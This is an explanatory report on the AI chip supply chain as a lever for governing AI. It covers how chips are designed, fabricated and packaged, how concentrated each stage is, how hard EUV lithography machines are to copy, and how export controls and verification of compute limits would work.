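# The AI compute supply chain as a lever for governing AI

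## How AI computing power is made and why governments use the chain

Computers train a modern AI model by adjusting its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model performs well on a very large body of data. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training and inference both take enormous amounts of arithmetic. In AI policy, "compute" means both the capacity to do that arithmetic and the hardware that supplies it.

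AI hardware comes from a long supply chain. One company designs a chip, another prints it onto silicon, others supply memory and machines, and cloud companies install the finished product in data centres. At several stages, only one firm or a handful can do the work. Some governments now use such stages as control points, where they apply rules.

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built for training or running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies first made for video games and which do many calculations at once. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a custom design for AI work. Nvidia's Rubin GPU is a convenient chip to follow from start to finish. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin systems, which contain the chip, had begun shipping in volume in the third quarter.

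### Designing and printing the chip

Nvidia designs chips but owns no chip factory, so the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* calls it a fabless company. Its engineers write a detailed model of the circuit's logic, then use electronic design automation (EDA) software, from firms such as Synopsys and Cadence, to turn that model into a physical layout. They design for one particular factory process from the start. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the factory gives the designer a process design kit, which contains the information needed to draw and check a chip that this factory can build. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer. Because the layout is made for one process, a designer who loses access to a factory would have to redo much of it before a different factory could make the chip.

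A chip factory is called a fab, and a company whose fabs make chips designed by others is called a foundry. Nvidia's foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for the Vera Rubin systems on its 5 nm and 3 nm nodes. A node is a generation of manufacturing process. The number in its name once referred to the size of real features on the chip. It no longer measures any one feature, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process.

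The fab starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across, from a supplier such as Japan's Shin-Etsu. The pattern for each layer comes on a photomask, which works like a stencil. Foundries make many of their own masks and buy others from firms such as Photronics. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine uses ultraviolet light to project the mask's pattern onto the coating. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and etching machines, made by Lam Research and others, remove the material under the gaps. Deposition machines, from suppliers such as Applied Materials, then add the next film of metal or insulator. Inspection machines from firms such as KLA detect defects before the fab spends more money on a bad wafer. The fab repeats this cycle for each layer.

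The most advanced lithography machines, sold only by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV), uses 193 nm light that passes through a layer of water. A fab without EUV can still get finer features than a single DUV exposure allows by printing one layer in several exposures, but this technique, called multiple patterning, is slower and leaves more room for error. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* puts the cost of a new fab at $10–20 billion, 70–80% of it for the machines. One EUV machine can cost nearly $400 million.

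Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is a big part of why chipmaking is so hard to enter. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of steps. If a process had 500 steps and each spoiled one chip in a thousand, about 39% of the chips would be defective by the end. A newcomer can own the right machines and still lose money on every wafer because too few of its chips work.

### Adding memory and joining the parts

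After wafer processing, a machine cuts the wafer into dies, the individual rectangles of patterned silicon. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has two compute dies and, according to Nvidia, a total of 336 billion transistors, the switches that do the calculating. Fast transistors are of little use if data reaches them slowly, so an AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked beside the processor and connected vertically through the silicon. Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron all supply it, according to The Korea Herald's *Huang confirms Vera Rubin in full production with Korean memory*.

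Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the memory stacks into one unit. Nvidia uses a TSMC technique called CoWoS, for chip on wafer on substrate. The dies sit side by side on an interposer, a layer that carries signals between them, and the assembly rests on a substrate from a supplier such as Kinsus. Specialist packaging firms, including Amkor and SPIL, also work for Nvidia.

Packaging was a fairly minor step for older chips, but it has been one of the tightest bottlenecks for AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic (processor) dies. Memory and packaging were therefore the main limits on output that year. Epoch AI also estimates that logic dies are made about 16 weeks before a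 finished chip ships and packaged about 8 weeks before, so dies and packages counted in the same month belong to different batches of chips.

### Servers, data centres and electricity

Manufacturers such as Foxconn build the packaged chips into servers. The flagship Rubin product is a whole rack, the NVL72, in which 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs) work as one machine. Nvidia rates a single Rubin GPU at 17.5 petaflops for training with eight-bit numbers, or 17,500 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation. They include bit length because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a raw count would overstate the performance of chips that use them. Rubin's TPP is 140,000, based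 on its eight-bit rating.

Racks go into a data centre, which supplies cooling, networking and backup power. Some AI developers own their data centres, but many rent from cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Renting complicates any rule about hardware, because a customer in one country can use chips in a data centre in another over a network, without any chip crossing a border. This is called remote access.

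Electricity is the last input. The International Energy Agency estimates that all data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity use. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that the tighter limit is local, because a region can lack substations and power lines even when the country has electricity to spare. In parts of West London, where data centres had helped use up grid capacity, some housing developers learned from 2022 onwards that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. For governments, electricity is much more useful as evidence of where the chips are than as something to withhold from a foreign country, since nearly every state generates its own.

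### The argument for governing compute

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave the first full statement of the idea that governments can steer AI through the compute supply chain. They credit Tim Hwang with being among the first to highlight it, in 2018. One part of their case is that compute matters to what AI can do, since otherwise controlling chips would not give governments meaningful control over AI. Performance improves fairly predictably as developers use more compute, and the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled roughly every six months, a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years.

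The other half is that governing compute is feasible, because compute has four properties that the other ingredients of AI mostly lack.

AI computing power is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place, with the buildings, cooling and power to support them. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. They concede that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building doesn't reveal what the computers in it are doing.

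Computing power is excludable, meaning its owner can keep others from using it. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and while one user occupies it, another can't. Data and algorithms are harder to keep from others once someone publishes them. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Computing power is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips, and each chip model has a known speed and memory. A regulator who learns that a company owns 100 NVL72 racks can calculate that the company could perform 10^26 operations in about nine days at full rated speed, and would need longer in practice. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above that size.

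And it comes from a concentrated supply chain, with TSMC and ASML the standard examples.

Sastry and colleagues scored compute against the alternatives. The ratings are their judgement; nobody has measured these things on a common scale.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
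| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained models | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The "medium" rating for excluding people from a trained model averages two very different situations. A developer can lock up weights it has never released. But nobody can recall weights once they are public or stolen, because the weights of the top open models come to only about one terabyte (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*) and fit on a portable drive.

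Of compute's four high ratings, the one for quantifiability seems the least secure. Counting chips is easy, but it doesn't show how much computation someone did with them, which is what laws tend to depend on. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The US order also set a threshold, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that these rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that no jurisdiction has built an independent technical means of checking them.

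Sastry and colleagues then describe three ways to use compute to govern AI. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, for instance through reports from cloud companies on their largest customers or an international register of AI chips. Allocation means changing who gets compute, for instance through subsidised machines for university researchers or export bans. Enforcement means making developers comply with rules. A regulator might have a cloud company cut off a developer who skipped a safety audit, or require chips that stop working when a digital licence expires. The paper presents the chip-level ideas as highly speculative, and not all of its 19 authors endorsed every proposal. They also warn that compute is a poor guide to the danger of small specialised models, which may need very little of it.

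### Three aims that need different things from the chain

Arguments about "compute governance" often go wrong because participants want different things from it. A stage of the supply chain can serve one purpose well but be nearly useless for another.

Denying compute to a rival is the aim with the longest record. It requires a stage of the supply chain that the rival cannot soon replace and that the denying governments can regulate. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, licenses the controlled sales. Its foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Denial does not need the rival's consent, and it can succeed even if a fair amount gets past the controls. IAPS expects China to produce only 1–2% as many AI chips as US companies in 2026 and attributes much of this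 gap to the equipment controls. It also reports that Huawei obtained immersion DUV machines through networks of affiliated companies.

A government can learn who has how much compute even if it can't block supply, but it needs chip output that can be counted and sellers who keep honest records. Each resale makes the task harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that locating chips is often a necessary step towards verifying anything else about them. It argues that governments could rule out covert, dangerous AI development if they had accounted for nearly all AI chips and could verify that those chips were being used for something else.

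Enforcing an agreed limit is the most demanding use of the chain. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that to ban training runs above a certain size, states would have to gather all large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes training cheaper, and let other states check all of it. States have to enforce the limit before training happens, because a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a copy can run on only a few. Smuggling 2% of the world's chips barely weakens a policy of denial, but it defeats an agreed limit if those chips are enough for one forbidden training run.

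That danger grows as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. All else equal, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years at the low end of that range and 28 at the high end. The range is too wide to give much idea of when a fixed limit would need lowering, but even at the low end it would be soon.

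The aims can also conflict. Denying chips to a rival gives it a reason to build its own supply chain, and a second chain that outsiders could not observe would make a later agreement hard to verify.

### Five questions to ask of any stage

Whatever the aim, the same questions help to decide whether a stage can carry a rule.

1. **How few hold it?** Governments matter here as well as firms. Three suppliers under one friendly government may be easier to work with than a single supplier under a reluctant one.
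2. **How long would a replacement take?** The answer depends on machines and also on tacit knowledge, the know-how held by people and teams that written instructions do not convey. China has already managed domestic substitution, replacing an imported tool, part or chip with one made at home, in equipment for simpler packaging and testing. It still relies on imported machines for lithography.
3. **Can its output be counted?** Chips and lithography machines are discrete objects with a buyer and a delivery address. Design software is a file, and a count of licences sold misses every pirated copy.
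4. **Can it be withheld after sale?** A cloud company can cut off a customer the same day. A chip in the buyer's own building runs until it fails, unless its maker built in some way to stop it. A lithography machine falls in between, since it needs spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers.
5. **What does withholding cost?** The seller loses revenue, and the other side may retaliate, as China did when it restricted exports of raw materials for chipmaking. The buyer, having lost a supplier, now has good reason to pay for a replacement that it might otherwise have put off for years.

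## Measuring how concentrated each stage is

Most published market shares cover a broader or older product than a rule would, so it is safer to measure concentration afresh. The analyst first defines the product as narrowly as the rule would and decides whether to count revenue, units or capacity. The next step is to count the firms that sell the product, then the sites where they make it, then the governments with authority over them. The analyst then does the same for the sellers' suppliers.

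### Defining the product

ASML's share of the lithography market can be 57% or 100%, depending on what counts as lithography. ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its 2025 annual report, records sales of 327 lithography machines that year. Nikon's *Financial Results for the year ended March 31, 2026* (2026) puts the whole chip lithography market at 570 machines. If the two companies count in the same way, ASML sold about 57% of the machines, which suggests that it leads the market but has real competitors.

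But most of those 570 machines print patterns too coarse for an AI chip's finest layers. ASML's only established rival in immersion DUV is Nikon, which sold 11 immersion machines in the year to March 2024, three the next year and none in the year to March 2026. Leaving aside Chinese toolmakers, ASML had the whole immersion market that year, and it has never had a competitor in EUV.

Market shares for memory can mislead in the same way. HBM is a special form of DRAM, the working memory in nearly every computer. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) gives Samsung 38% of DRAM revenue, SK hynix 29%, Micron 21% and the Chinese company CXMT 9%. For HBM alone, Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK hynix 50% in the second quarter, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, and lists no share for CXMT. Anyone who used the DRAM figures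 for a rule about HBM would mistake Samsung for the market leader and attribute 9% of the market to China, which had no recorded share.

### Revenue, units or capacity

Revenue is the easiest figure to find, but it moves with prices, so a company can gain revenue share without making more chips. IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on Counterpoint's data, put DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly five times the level of a year earlier. Shipments had grown only about 4% on the previous quarter, and Counterpoint attributed the boom mainly to prices.

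Measuring concentration in units suits a regulator who wants to count or track machines, but it gives a cheap machine the same weight as an expensive one. ASML sold 327 machines in 2025, of which 48 (15%) were EUV machines, yet EUV became the largest source of its system revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*.

Capacity is the best measure of whether other sellers could fill a gap, but it's the measure companies disclose least. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), an analysis for the market researcher IDC, reports that TSMC raised its monthly targets to 165,000 wafers for the 3 nm node and 125,000 for CoWoS packaging. Comparable figures for TSMC's rivals would be a better guide to their ability to replace it than any revenue share.

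### "90% of advanced chips"

Estimates of TSMC's share of chip manufacturing range from 44% to 99%, depending largely on which companies and chips are counted. Zeng forecasts 44% for 2026, using a broad definition that includes companies making chips for themselves. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts TSMC's share of revenue among foundries alone at 75%. The OECD cites 90% for the most advanced chips and 99% for AI accelerators, both from 2024.

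These figures differ almost entirely because they use different denominators. When the definitions are similar, the figures nearly match. For the second quarter of 2026, TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share at 72.5%, and Counterpoint puts it at 73%.

The 90% figure is the one that people quote most, and it is probably the least useful for AI policy. It depends on where "advanced" begins. A cut-off at 7 nm lets in SMIC, China's largest foundry. A cut-off at 2 nm would have given TSMC nothing at all in early 2026: according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on sale in the first quarter, while TSMC's first was due in the third. (Node names are loose enough that the three processes may not be equivalent.)

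AI chips are also a tiny part of the "advanced" category. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) repeats an estimate by Belfield, Sastry and colleagues that state-of-the-art AI chips are less than 1% of all chips made on processes finer than 7 nm. A share of advanced chips by number therefore mostly reflects chips for phones and PCs.

For a rule about AI, the 99% figure is the most appropriate. It is TSMC's own claim about accelerators made with TSMC technologies, but it is consistent with IAPS's very low forecast for China's output of AI chips.

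### The stages side by side

The latest figures differ in date and in what they measure, so comparing percentages between rows would be a mistake.

| Stage | Leading sellers | Period | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, over 80% | 2025 | GPUs used for AI, which leaves out Google's TPU and similar chips (OECD) |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Arm, over 60% together | 2025 | Market for design software (OECD) |
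| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 2025 | 48 machines sold (ASML) |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, close to 100% | Year to March 2026 | Machines sold; Nikon sold none (Nikon) |
| Etching and deposition tools | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | – | Main sellers only |
| Foundry work, leading edge | TSMC, 90% | 2024 | Contracts for the most advanced chips (OECD) |
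| Foundry work, all nodes | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6%, SMIC 5% | Q3 2026 | Revenue (Counterpoint Research) |
| HBM | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Q2 2026 | HBM sales (Counterpoint Research) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month | March 2026 | Capacity target, not a share (Zeng) |
| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm (all Japan) | – | Main sellers only |
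| Wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan), GlobalWafers (Taiwan), Siltronic (Germany), SK Siltron (South Korea) | – | Main sellers only |
| Ownership of AI data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, over 60% together | 2025 | All cloud services, as a stand-in (OECD) |

The design-software row mixes two products because it includes Arm, which mainly sells ready-made circuit designs. Cloud revenue is a poor measure of who owns AI chips, because it includes ordinary web hosting and leaves out companies that build clusters for their own use. Estimates of cloud share also vary across the national studies that the OECD collected, from 40% to 62% for Amazon and from 10% to 35% for Microsoft.

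Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, has four main sellers, but all four are under the Japanese government's jurisdiction. Counting firms therefore understates how concentrated control over the supply is.

### The concentration index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of every seller's squared percentage share. The index is 10,000 for a market with a single seller and 100 for one with a hundred sellers that have 1% each. Squaring gives large sellers most of the weight, so leaving small ones out of the data hardly changes the result. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

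For HBM in the second quarter of 2026:

50² + 33² + 18² = 2,500 + 1,089 + 324 = 3,913

That is equivalent to about 2.6 firms of equal size. A year earlier the same three companies had 64%, 15% and 21%, for an index of 4,762. The number of sellers did not change over the year, but Samsung became a much more serious alternative to SK hynix.

For foundry work across all nodes in the third quarter of 2026:

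75² + 6² + 5² + 4² + 3² = 5,711

The last two terms represent the foundries UMC and GlobalFoundries. Including the smaller firms, which hold 7% of the market, would add less than 20 points to the index. The result is equivalent to a market split equally among 1.75 firms. At the leading edge, where TSMC has 90%, the index is between 8,100 and 8,200, depending on how TSMC's rivals split the remaining 10%.

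Merger regulators use the index to judge whether companies could raise prices. A government planning a control should recalculate it using countries' shares instead of companies'. SK hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so the index for HBM becomes 83² + 18², or 7,213. Counterpoint's research director expects Samsung to have the largest HBM share in 2027, according to IT之家. That would matter a great deal to Nvidia's buyers, but an export-control official would need Seoul's cooperation either way. A company's headquarters only roughly indicates which governments control its output, however. Micron is American, but it has large memory fabs in Taiwan and Japan, whose governments have their own authority over what leaves those sites.

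The index also doesn't reflect which countries hold the shares. If two cooperating countries each have half of a market, the index by country is 5,000. If one cooperating country has 90% and the target of the control has 10%, the index is 8,200. The second market is more concentrated, but denial would be less effective there because the target already has a working industry that it can expand. Any assessment should therefore report the share held outside the coalition separately, with an estimate of how fast it could grow.

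### One tier down

Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company in which ASML holds a 24.9% stake, is the only supplier of the optics for ASML's EUV machines. If Zeiss could not produce for a prolonged period, ASML "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business", according to a company filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*. ASML's purchases from Zeiss came to €4.41 billion in 2025, equal to more than a quarter of its cost of sales.

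Zeiss's output therefore limits how many EUV machines can be built. ASML plans to build about 65 of the standard type in 2026 and to raise capacity by about 30% for 2027, which would mean roughly 85. The mirrors take months to make, and Zeiss has held up EUV production before (van Gerven, 2026, *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*). Zeiss is expanding its headquarters site in Oberkochen and adding capacity at another site, and it says it can expand further if needed.

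The extra tier makes another government relevant to policy. The Netherlands can block the export of an EUV machine by refusing a licence, but a country trying to build its own machine would want the mirrors, which are under German jurisdiction.

Looking one tier down can also show that seemingly separate stages depend on the same firm. A stack of HBM sits on a base die, which carries signals between the memory and the processor. In HBM4, the newest generation, this die is a logic chip. SK hynix, the largest of the three HBM sellers, has TSMC make it, so SK hynix can't ship its newest product without TSMC. Samsung uses its own foundry, where TrendForce reports that HBM base dies are among the new advanced orders.

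Nobody can trace every part this way, since ASML alone has thousands of suppliers. A workable rule is to keep tracing the supply chain for parts that only one or two firms can make, and to stop where a buyer could switch suppliers within a few months.

### Why the share is high

ASML scores 10,000 in EUV and close to 10,000 in immersion DUV, but the two monopolies are very different. According to the OECD, Nikon and Canon have never managed to make EUV work commercially. Nikon can make immersion machines but has trouble selling them. It forecasts three sales in the year to March 2027, and its chief executive told the newspaper Nikkei that orders from major chipmakers were close and that Nikon could undercut ASML on price.

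Part of the obstacle is compatibility, because a chip's layers have to line up with one another. Nikon would have to show that its machines can align to layers that an ASML machine has already printed, as van Gerven (2026) points out in *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business*. A fab full of ASML equipment has good reason not to try Nikon's, but it would have more reason to if it couldn't buy from ASML. The effectiveness of a Dutch control on immersion machines therefore depends on Japan's willingness to match it.

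Nvidia's position rests more on habit than on anything physical. CUDA, its software for programming its GPUs, has become the de facto industry standard, and the OECD lists it among the reasons AMD has struggled to catch up. This lock-in is strong while customers can still buy Nvidia chips, because they can avoid the expense of rewriting their software. An export ban takes away that option. In 2025 Nvidia had an estimated 54% of China's market for AI accelerators and Huawei already had 28%.

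Patents are an even weaker basis for denying access. They expire after about 20 years and bind a rival only where a court will enforce them. A government that has just lost access to a product has little reason to protect the foreign patents on it.

A useful test of whether market share overstates the leading seller's leverage is how its customers would cope if it withdrew tomorrow and they had unlimited money. The share overstates the leverage if they could manage within a year or two by rewriting software or accepting a clumsier product, but not if they would still be waiting for a machine that nobody else knows how to build.

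### The comparison with nuclear goods

Belfield argues that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate nuclear export controls, keeps a list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. Citing Doyle (2019), Belfield writes that each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three, and several have only one.

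He is right on this narrow point. A coalition can deny someone a product by controlling just one stage the product depends on, so it is fair to single out the stage with the fewest makers on each side. That stage has six makers on the nuclear list and one in compute.

But the two counts measure somewhat different kinds of things. The nuclear list includes fairly general industrial goods, such as machine tools, vacuum pumps and high-strength steel, while an EUV machine is a complete, highly specialised system. A list of the pumps, valves and motors inside a chip fab would presumably produce some large numbers too.

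EUV machines are also easier to do without than enriched uranium. A bomb needs enough uranium enriched to a high enough level. AI computing has no comparable cut-off, because a country without EUV machines can make slower chips and use more of them, though this costs more and uses more electricity. ASML's monopoly therefore makes the best chips scarce without giving it a monopoly on computing power.

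Belfield expects the concentration to last, partly because several near-monopolies have kept high profit margins despite other companies' attempts to compete. This is reasonable, but margins are a poor guide to which positions are safest. Nvidia's gross margin is over 70% and ASML's was 52.8% in 2025, yet Nvidia is the one facing a growing number of competitors.

### Where second sources are growing

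Chip design is spreading to more companies faster than any other stage. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta all design their own AI chips. Customers have mostly had to rent these from the company that designed them, though the OECD notes reports that Google wants to place its TPUs with other cloud providers. AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, has a large supply agreement with OpenAI.

This gives governments more designers to regulate but not many more factories. TSMC makes most of the new chips as well as Nvidia's, and TrendForce attributes TSMC's fully booked 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines to demand for both GPUs and the custom alternatives. As Nvidia's share of the market falls each year, a rule that names Nvidia loses much more coverage than one that applies at the foundry.

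Foundry work is becoming more concentrated. According to Counterpoint Research, TSMC's share rose from 65% in the second quarter of 2024 to 75% in the third quarter of 2026, while Samsung's fell from 10% to 6%. Intel and Samsung were first to market with 2 nm processors, but they had designed those processors themselves. Counterpoint still considers Samsung's yield the key to winning outside orders. HBM is the only manufacturing stage where shares have clearly evened out, but no new company has entered the market, and the main memory makers' new fabs will not start production until 2028.

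The location of advanced chipmaking is changing more than its ownership. TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona. Intel has started large-scale production of its most advanced chips in the United States after a $32 billion investment, according to the OECD. Samsung has built a fab for 2 nm chips in Taylor, Texas, and Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy state backing, plans to begin 2 nm production in Hokkaido in 2027. TSMC's first fab in Japan and the one it is building in Dresden are for older nodes, so they add little to the supply of AI chips.

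A TSMC fab in Arizona adds a site, but the number of firms stays at one. The new site reduces the damage if production in Taiwan is disrupted, and it brings part of the output directly under US law. Only Intel, Samsung and Rapidus could raise the number of firms, and none of them yet makes leading AI chips for outside customers in large numbers.

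## Judging how hard the machines are to copy

ASML's monopoly on EUV machines gives governments leverage only while nobody else can build them. To judge how long the leverage might last, it helps to know what the machines have to do, why they took so long to develop, and how well a chipmaker can manage without them.

### Inside an EUV machine

The light comes from molten tin, because neither a lamp nor a laser can produce it directly. The machine sends 50,000 droplets of tin a second into a vacuum chamber, where a laser strikes each one twice, according to Heise's *EUV Lithography*. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons, which gives off EUV light. ASML's *Our business strategy* gives a rate of 60,000 droplets a second for its latest commercial sources. The lasers reach 40 kilowatts, but the EUV output is only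 in the hundreds of watts.

A curved mirror called the collector gathers the light and directs it into the rest of the machine. The collector faces the exploding tin, so debris can coat it and dim the light. In Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, says a useful light source is powerful, reliable and low in contamination.

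Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine has to send the light through a vacuum and focus it with mirrors instead of lenses. Each Zeiss mirror has more than 100 thin layers. A single layer reflects very little light, but the layers are spaced so that their reflections reinforce one another. The mask is a mirror too, with a light-absorbing pattern on top. Other mirrors shrink the image of that pattern and project it onto the wafer.

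The wafer lies on a stage that moves it under the light in step with the mask. ASML's main EUV model exposes 220 wafers an hour, or about one every 16 seconds, according to the company's *Strategic report*. The stage has to work at that speed and still place each pattern within a few nanometres of the right position.

Before exposing a wafer, the machine locates the marks that earlier layers left on it and adjusts the new pattern to fit. Separate machines then measure the result and send back corrections, but their measurements also contain errors. *Embracing Chaos* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) reports that uncertainty in measurement and inspection sometimes uses up more than a quarter of the total error a fab can allow.

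An immersion DUV machine needs similar stages and alignment, but its light is much easier to handle. An argon fluoride laser produces it directly, and glass lenses focus it. The water above the wafer lets the lens focus light from steeper angles, which sharpens the image.

### The resolution formula

The finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

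Pitch is the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next, so half-pitch is roughly the width of a line in a dense pattern. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the mask design, the angle of the lighting and the photoresist. For immersion DUV, with a k₁ of 0.27, a wavelength of 193 nm and a numerical aperture of 1.35, the half-pitch is 0.27 × 193 / 1.35 = 38.6 nm.

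| Machine | k₁ | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 0.27 | 193 nm | 1.35 | 39 nm |
| Standard EUV | 0.32 | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 13 nm |
| High-aperture EUV | 0.32 | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 8 nm |

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than the deep ultraviolet light used in immersion machines, but the standard EUV machine prints lines only three times finer. This is mainly because its mirrors gather a much narrower cone of light than an immersion machine's lens, which focuses light through water.

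Better engineering can't make the pattern from a single DUV exposure much finer. For a dense pattern of lines, k₁ can't physically go below 0.25, and at that limit an immersion machine would print 36 nm instead of 39 nm. A chipmaker without EUV needs another way to make finer patterns.

### Why source power is critical

Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light that reaches it. After ten reflections, this much is left:

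0.70¹⁰ = 0.028

A 250-watt source therefore delivers about 7 watts to the wafer. Because the losses compound, small flaws in the mirrors greatly reduce the light that arrives. If each mirror reflected 65% instead, only 1.3% of the light would reach the wafer, less than half as much. A company copying the machine with these slightly worse mirrors would need a source more than twice as powerful to deliver the same 7 watts.

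Weak light also causes defects. An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a DUV photon, so the same dose of energy contains about one-fourteenth as many photons, as Patel and Ahmad point out. With fewer photons, chance plays a bigger part in whether a tiny spot on the wafer gets enough light. A chip may have 100 billion contacts between its layers, and one missing contact can ruin it unless the designers built in a spare. The fab can expose each wafer for longer, but then it makes fewer wafers.

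### From prototype to production

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001. It told Reuters that the technology did not produce commercial chips until 2019. Much of the delay came from the light source. The first prototype that ASML released to customers, in 2010, had a one-watt source, enough for experiments but far too weak for a factory. Engineers raised the power partly by flattening the tin droplets before the main laser pulse and by stopping the plasma from disturbing the laser. Power reached 250 watts in 2018, enough to expose 125 wafers an hour, and chipmakers could begin volume production.

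Some experts had doubted that EUV would be ready on time. Patel and Ahmad recall that Chris Mack, a well-known lithography specialist, bet a Lotus sports car that it would miss a particular date.

IAPS estimates that commercialising EUV took €6 billion and 17 years of research and development. The €6 billion is less than the price of one advanced fab, and ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development across all its products in 2025 alone. A determined government could easily spend several times as much, but it is much less clear that this would shorten the work in proportion, because engineers have to build a light source, run it and see what fails before they can design a better one.

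On the other hand, copying the machines would probably take less than 17 years. ASML had to compare several kinds of light source and find out whether EUV could work in a factory at all. Koch makes this point about China, which already knows that commercial EUV exists.

ASML's machines also keep improving. In April 2025, ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt EUV light source that fires lasers at 100,000 tin droplets a second. Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026) reports that the new method shapes the tin with two laser bursts instead of one. Heise expects the technology to be ready for mass production by 2030, at 330 wafers an hour. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, gives a longer-term projection of 400–500 wafers an hour.

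Buyers pay for the extra speed. ASML told investors that when output rose from 160 to 220 wafers an hour, the price rose to match, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts EUV system sales for 2025 at €11.6 billion. That is about €240 million for each of the 48 machines, though the average includes four of the more expensive high-aperture machines.

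### Multiple patterning as a substitute

The densest wires on a 7 nm-class chip have a pitch of about 40 nm. A single immersion exposure can print a pitch no finer than about 77 nm, twice the half-pitch in the table. Chipmakers use two main kinds of multiple patterning to print the finer pitch.

A fab can split the pattern between several masks, print and etch one part, and then print the next part in the gaps. Or it can print a set of lines once, coat their sides with a thin film called a spacer, and remove the original lines. The film on each side stays behind, so every printed line becomes two. Doing this twice turns one line into four.

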